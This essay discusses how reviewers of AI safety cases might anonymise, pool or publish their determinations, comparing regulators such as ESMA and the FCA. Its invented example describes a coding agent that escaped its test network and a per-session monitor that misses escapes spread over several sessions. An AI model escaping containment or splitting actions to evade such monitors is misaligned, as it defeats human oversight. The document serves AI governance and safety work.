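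Shuffling the words of a model's output would do little to hide which model wrote it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identified whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek 97.1% of the time, and reports that its accuracy hardly fell when the words were in random order. Paraphrasing the output is safer, but the reviewer's wording can identify the reviewer. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Since each AI evaluator works with only a few developers, knowing the reviewer reduces the number of developers the decision could be about.

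Pseudonyms have a similar weakness. Consistent names let readers follow one model through several tests, but each new result is another clue to which model it is. In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute published test results for five models from "major labs" under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

### Removing details from one determination

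The following determination is invented. The details most likely to identify the developer are in bold, with labels.

> **In August 2026** (date), a developer asked for a review of its safety case for **a coding agent that works unattended for several days** (model type). The developer argued that it would catch any agent that tried to leave its test network. **In May, an agent had escaped through a software package server and reached another company's computers** (incident). The developer had then added **a monitor that reads each session's commands separately** (safeguard), which caught 98 of 100 staged escapes. The reviewer found this evidence insufficient because every staged escape took place within one session, whereas the agent in May had spread its escape over four.

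Removing the date makes a determination only slightly less useful to later reviewers. They can't tell which generation of models it concerns, but they can still follow the reasoning.

Removing the model type loses somewhat more useful information. The objection applies to agents that can carry work over from one session to the next. Without the model type, a reviewer might mistakenly apply it to a chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations.

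Neither removal has protected the developer, because anyone who remembers the incident in May can still name it. The editor therefore has to remove the incident too, including the comparison in the last sentence:

> A developer argued that it would catch any AI system that tried to leave its test network. It used a monitor that reads the commands from each session separately, and the monitor caught 98 of 100 staged escapes. The reviewer found this evidence insufficient because each staged escape took place within a single session.

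If a different developer submits a similar monitor with similar tests, another reviewer will still know from the text to ask about escapes that take several sessions. But the text no longer shows that such escapes happen, so the developer could dismiss them as speculation.

If only one or two companies are known to monitor sessions separately, the safeguard still identifies the developer. Removing it leaves this:

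> A developer argued that it would catch any AI system that tried to leave the test network. The developer's safeguard passed nearly all its tests, but the reviewer found this evidence insufficient because the tests left out some realistic ways to escape.

This text could describe any of the six companies, but another reviewer can no longer use it to decide a similar case. Every set of tests leaves out some realistic escapes, so a reviewer could cite the text against any safety case. A monitor that keeps a record across sessions might deserve approval, but the text doesn't explain why.

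An editor who removed the incident first might have been able to keep the model type, which helps later reviewers more than it helps people trying to identify the company. The editor could also replace the description of the incident with a sentence stating its role in the argument: "The reviewer had evidence that a real agent had spread an escape over several sessions." That restores the reason for taking such escapes seriously without revealing whose agent it was.

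### An unnamed technique is still disclosed

Hiding a company's identity does not protect its trade secrets. Suppose the monitor in the example works unusually well because it compares each command with a particular pattern in the model's internal activity. If the determination describes the pattern, any rival can copy it without knowing who discovered it. The developer would then lose its competitive advantage and probably the legal protection for its trade secret, even though anonymity had protected its reputation.

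A reviewer could also name the company in a determination without revealing confidential technical details. For example, the reviewer could state that the company's evidence about its monitor was insufficient because the tests were too short, without describing how the monitor works.

The monitor's blind spot would still be unsafe to publish without the company's name, because an attacker could try all six companies. The reviewer might therefore have to wait until developers have fixed the weakness before publishing it.

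### What each remedy protects and loses

A publisher has several alternatives to deleting details until the text is useless.

| Remedy | Hides the company? | Protects trade secrets? | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay publication | Hardly, if the facts stay in | Only those that have lost their value by then | The rules or models may have changed |
| Pool several cases | Partly | Usually | The link between one case's facts and its outcome |
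| State only the principle | Usually | Usually | The facts that show when the principle applies |
| Use a hypothetical case | Usually, if the writers change enough | Yes, if the technique is invented too | Readers can't check it against a real decision |
| Name the company and redact secrets | No | Yes | Any reasons that depend on the secrets |
| Share full reasons among cleared reviewers | Only from the public | Partly, since more people know them | Public scrutiny |

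The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) combines delay with sharing among cleared reviewers. Each country in the European Economic Area has an authority that checks listed companies' financial statements. Under ESMA's *Guidelines On enforcement of financial information* (2020), these authorities enter decisions in a shared database and discuss them in a permanent working group. According to ESMA's *Enforcement of Corporate Reporting*, they also use the group to coordinate their views before deciding their own cases. If accounting rules are unclear or conflict, the group can refer the question to the body that writes them.

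FSMA's *Decisions by supervisors regarding enforcement of IFRSs* explains that the database is confidential, but that ESMA publishes extracts after the group has discussed the decisions. According to ESMA, a 2020 extract contained eight decisions made between May 2018 and October 2019, each tied to a specific set of facts. Including these facts makes the decisions useful to other companies and their auditors.

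A delay of that length works for accounting rules that last for years. AI companies rewrite their safety policies much more often, so a determination published a year late might apply a rule that the company had dropped. Delay also would not increase the number of companies that the decision could be about. It might make the company easier to identify, because the company may have disclosed the incident by then.

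Confidential sharing preserves the most reasoning behind a decision. A reviewer at one evaluator could read why another evaluator had rejected a monitor and ask how much the incident had mattered. But European accounting authorities are public bodies that follow common guidelines, whereas AI evaluators are mostly private organisations bound by separate contracts. METR does not tell all its own staff which developer's unreleased model it is testing, so telling other evaluators would be a large change. Developers would have to agree to the sharing or a law would have to require it, and each additional reader could leak a secret.

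The number of readers could at least be small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by NPR, puts the whole field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. The group of readers could start with the handful that already have access to confidential evidence. They could wait to share their reasons until each reviewer had recorded its own conclusion. Otherwise, their agreement might only show that they had talked to each other.

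A principle is easier to publish than a full decision, but it needs enough detail to rule something out. "Tests should be realistic" is too vague to have changed how anybody judged the monitor, but "If an agent can carry work from one session to the next, tests should include escapes that take several sessions" would have changed it. The more detailed principle reveals nothing about who prompted it, and it restores the relevant information about the model type.

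A hypothetical case can include facts that a principle leaves out. Its writers could replace the coding agent with a research agent and invent a different escape route from the network, while keeping the fact that the tests covered only one session and an escape would take longer. Readers would need a list of the facts that mattered to the decision, or they might treat an invented fact as important. They would also have to trust that the hypothetical matches the real decision, though a second reviewer with access to both could confirm this.

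Evaluators could also use the published hypotheticals as practice cases to find out where they disagree.

### Pooled reports

In late 2025, METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at individual companies and combine the results into public industry reports (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). It did this with four companies in early 2026, producing private company reports and one public report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the arrangement. The participants' names were public, so combining the results could hide only which company each finding was about.

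Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) has a larger pool of systems to draw on. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses mainly aggregated results from two years of research on more than 30 systems. The report is meant to show trends rather than compare particular models or developers.

When few companies are reviewed, even a count can reveal individual answers. Suppose a reviewer reports that three of four companies had tested their monitors only against one-session escapes. The fourth company knows its own answer, so it can tell that all three rivals had this weakness. If the count is four out of four, every reader knows how each company answered.

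A second report can reveal more. If a fifth company joins and the count rises from three to four, readers who believe nothing changed at the other companies can infer the newcomer's answer. The publisher could write "most companies" both times, which would protect the newcomer but hide any real change.

Pooling findings across companies helps show how common a weakness is in the industry, but it is much less useful as precedent. A reviewer who learns that three of four companies ran short tests still doesn't know whether METR accepted any of their monitors, or what else would have persuaded it.

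### Whether to name the company

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed in 2024 to announce more of its investigations under a public interest test, and industry bodies objected to the naming of firms, according to Mondaq. Respondents asked the FCA to publish anonymised information about themes in its investigations instead, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The FCA kept its old rule of naming a firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances.

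*Enforcement Watch 1* (2026) reports that the FCA opened 12 operations into authorised firms between June and December 2025. The FCA named one of the firms and confirmed that it was investigating two insurers "in the home and travel markets" without naming them. Many insurers sell such policies, so the description protects the two firms fairly well. In AI, even an equivalent description such as "a developer of frontier models" would fit only a handful of companies.

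The named firm, The Claims Protection Agency, challenged the decision in the High Court, which accepted that publicity could harm the firm but found that the need to protect consumers outweighed this. The FCA had not yet concluded that the firm had broken any rule. A determination on a safety case comes after the reviewer has examined the evidence, so the objection that publicity comes too early is weaker in that case.

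The main argument for naming AI developers is that anonymity gives them little protection and can harm their rivals. If a review of six companies reported that an unnamed one had ignored an escape by one of its agents, journalists would probably ask all six about it. Each truthful denial would increase suspicion of the rest. After four denials, the innocent one of the remaining two companies would stay under suspicion unless it also denied the claim, which would expose the other.

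Naming the companies also lets readers see patterns. Five anonymised determinations about weak monitors could describe five companies or one company that made the same mistake five times. Readers who know the names can check whether a reviewer was more lenient with one company than with another, and whether a company's own account of the review left out the main objection.

An argument against naming developers is that most can still decide whether to let reviewers in, and naming may make the more open ones look worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. A developer that disliked an evaluator's naming policy could choose another evaluator. A legal duty that covered every developer would largely remove this problem, but one evaluator's policy would not.

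Naming the company can also do damage that a correction won't undo. A reviewer might misread a test, or publish a real weakness before the company has fixed it, and attackers who knew the company's name would know which systems to target. Both risks are reasons to let the company check the facts and fix the flaw before publication. They are weaker reasons for permanent anonymity, since outsiders may identify the company anyway.

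Naming the developer and redacting its secrets seems better than anonymity when a full determination concerns one of six companies, provided the developer has had a fixed period to correct errors and repair weaknesses. The redactions will sometimes remove the reasons that another reviewer needs most. In those cases, the lesson could be published as a hypothetical case, and cleared reviewers could read the full original.
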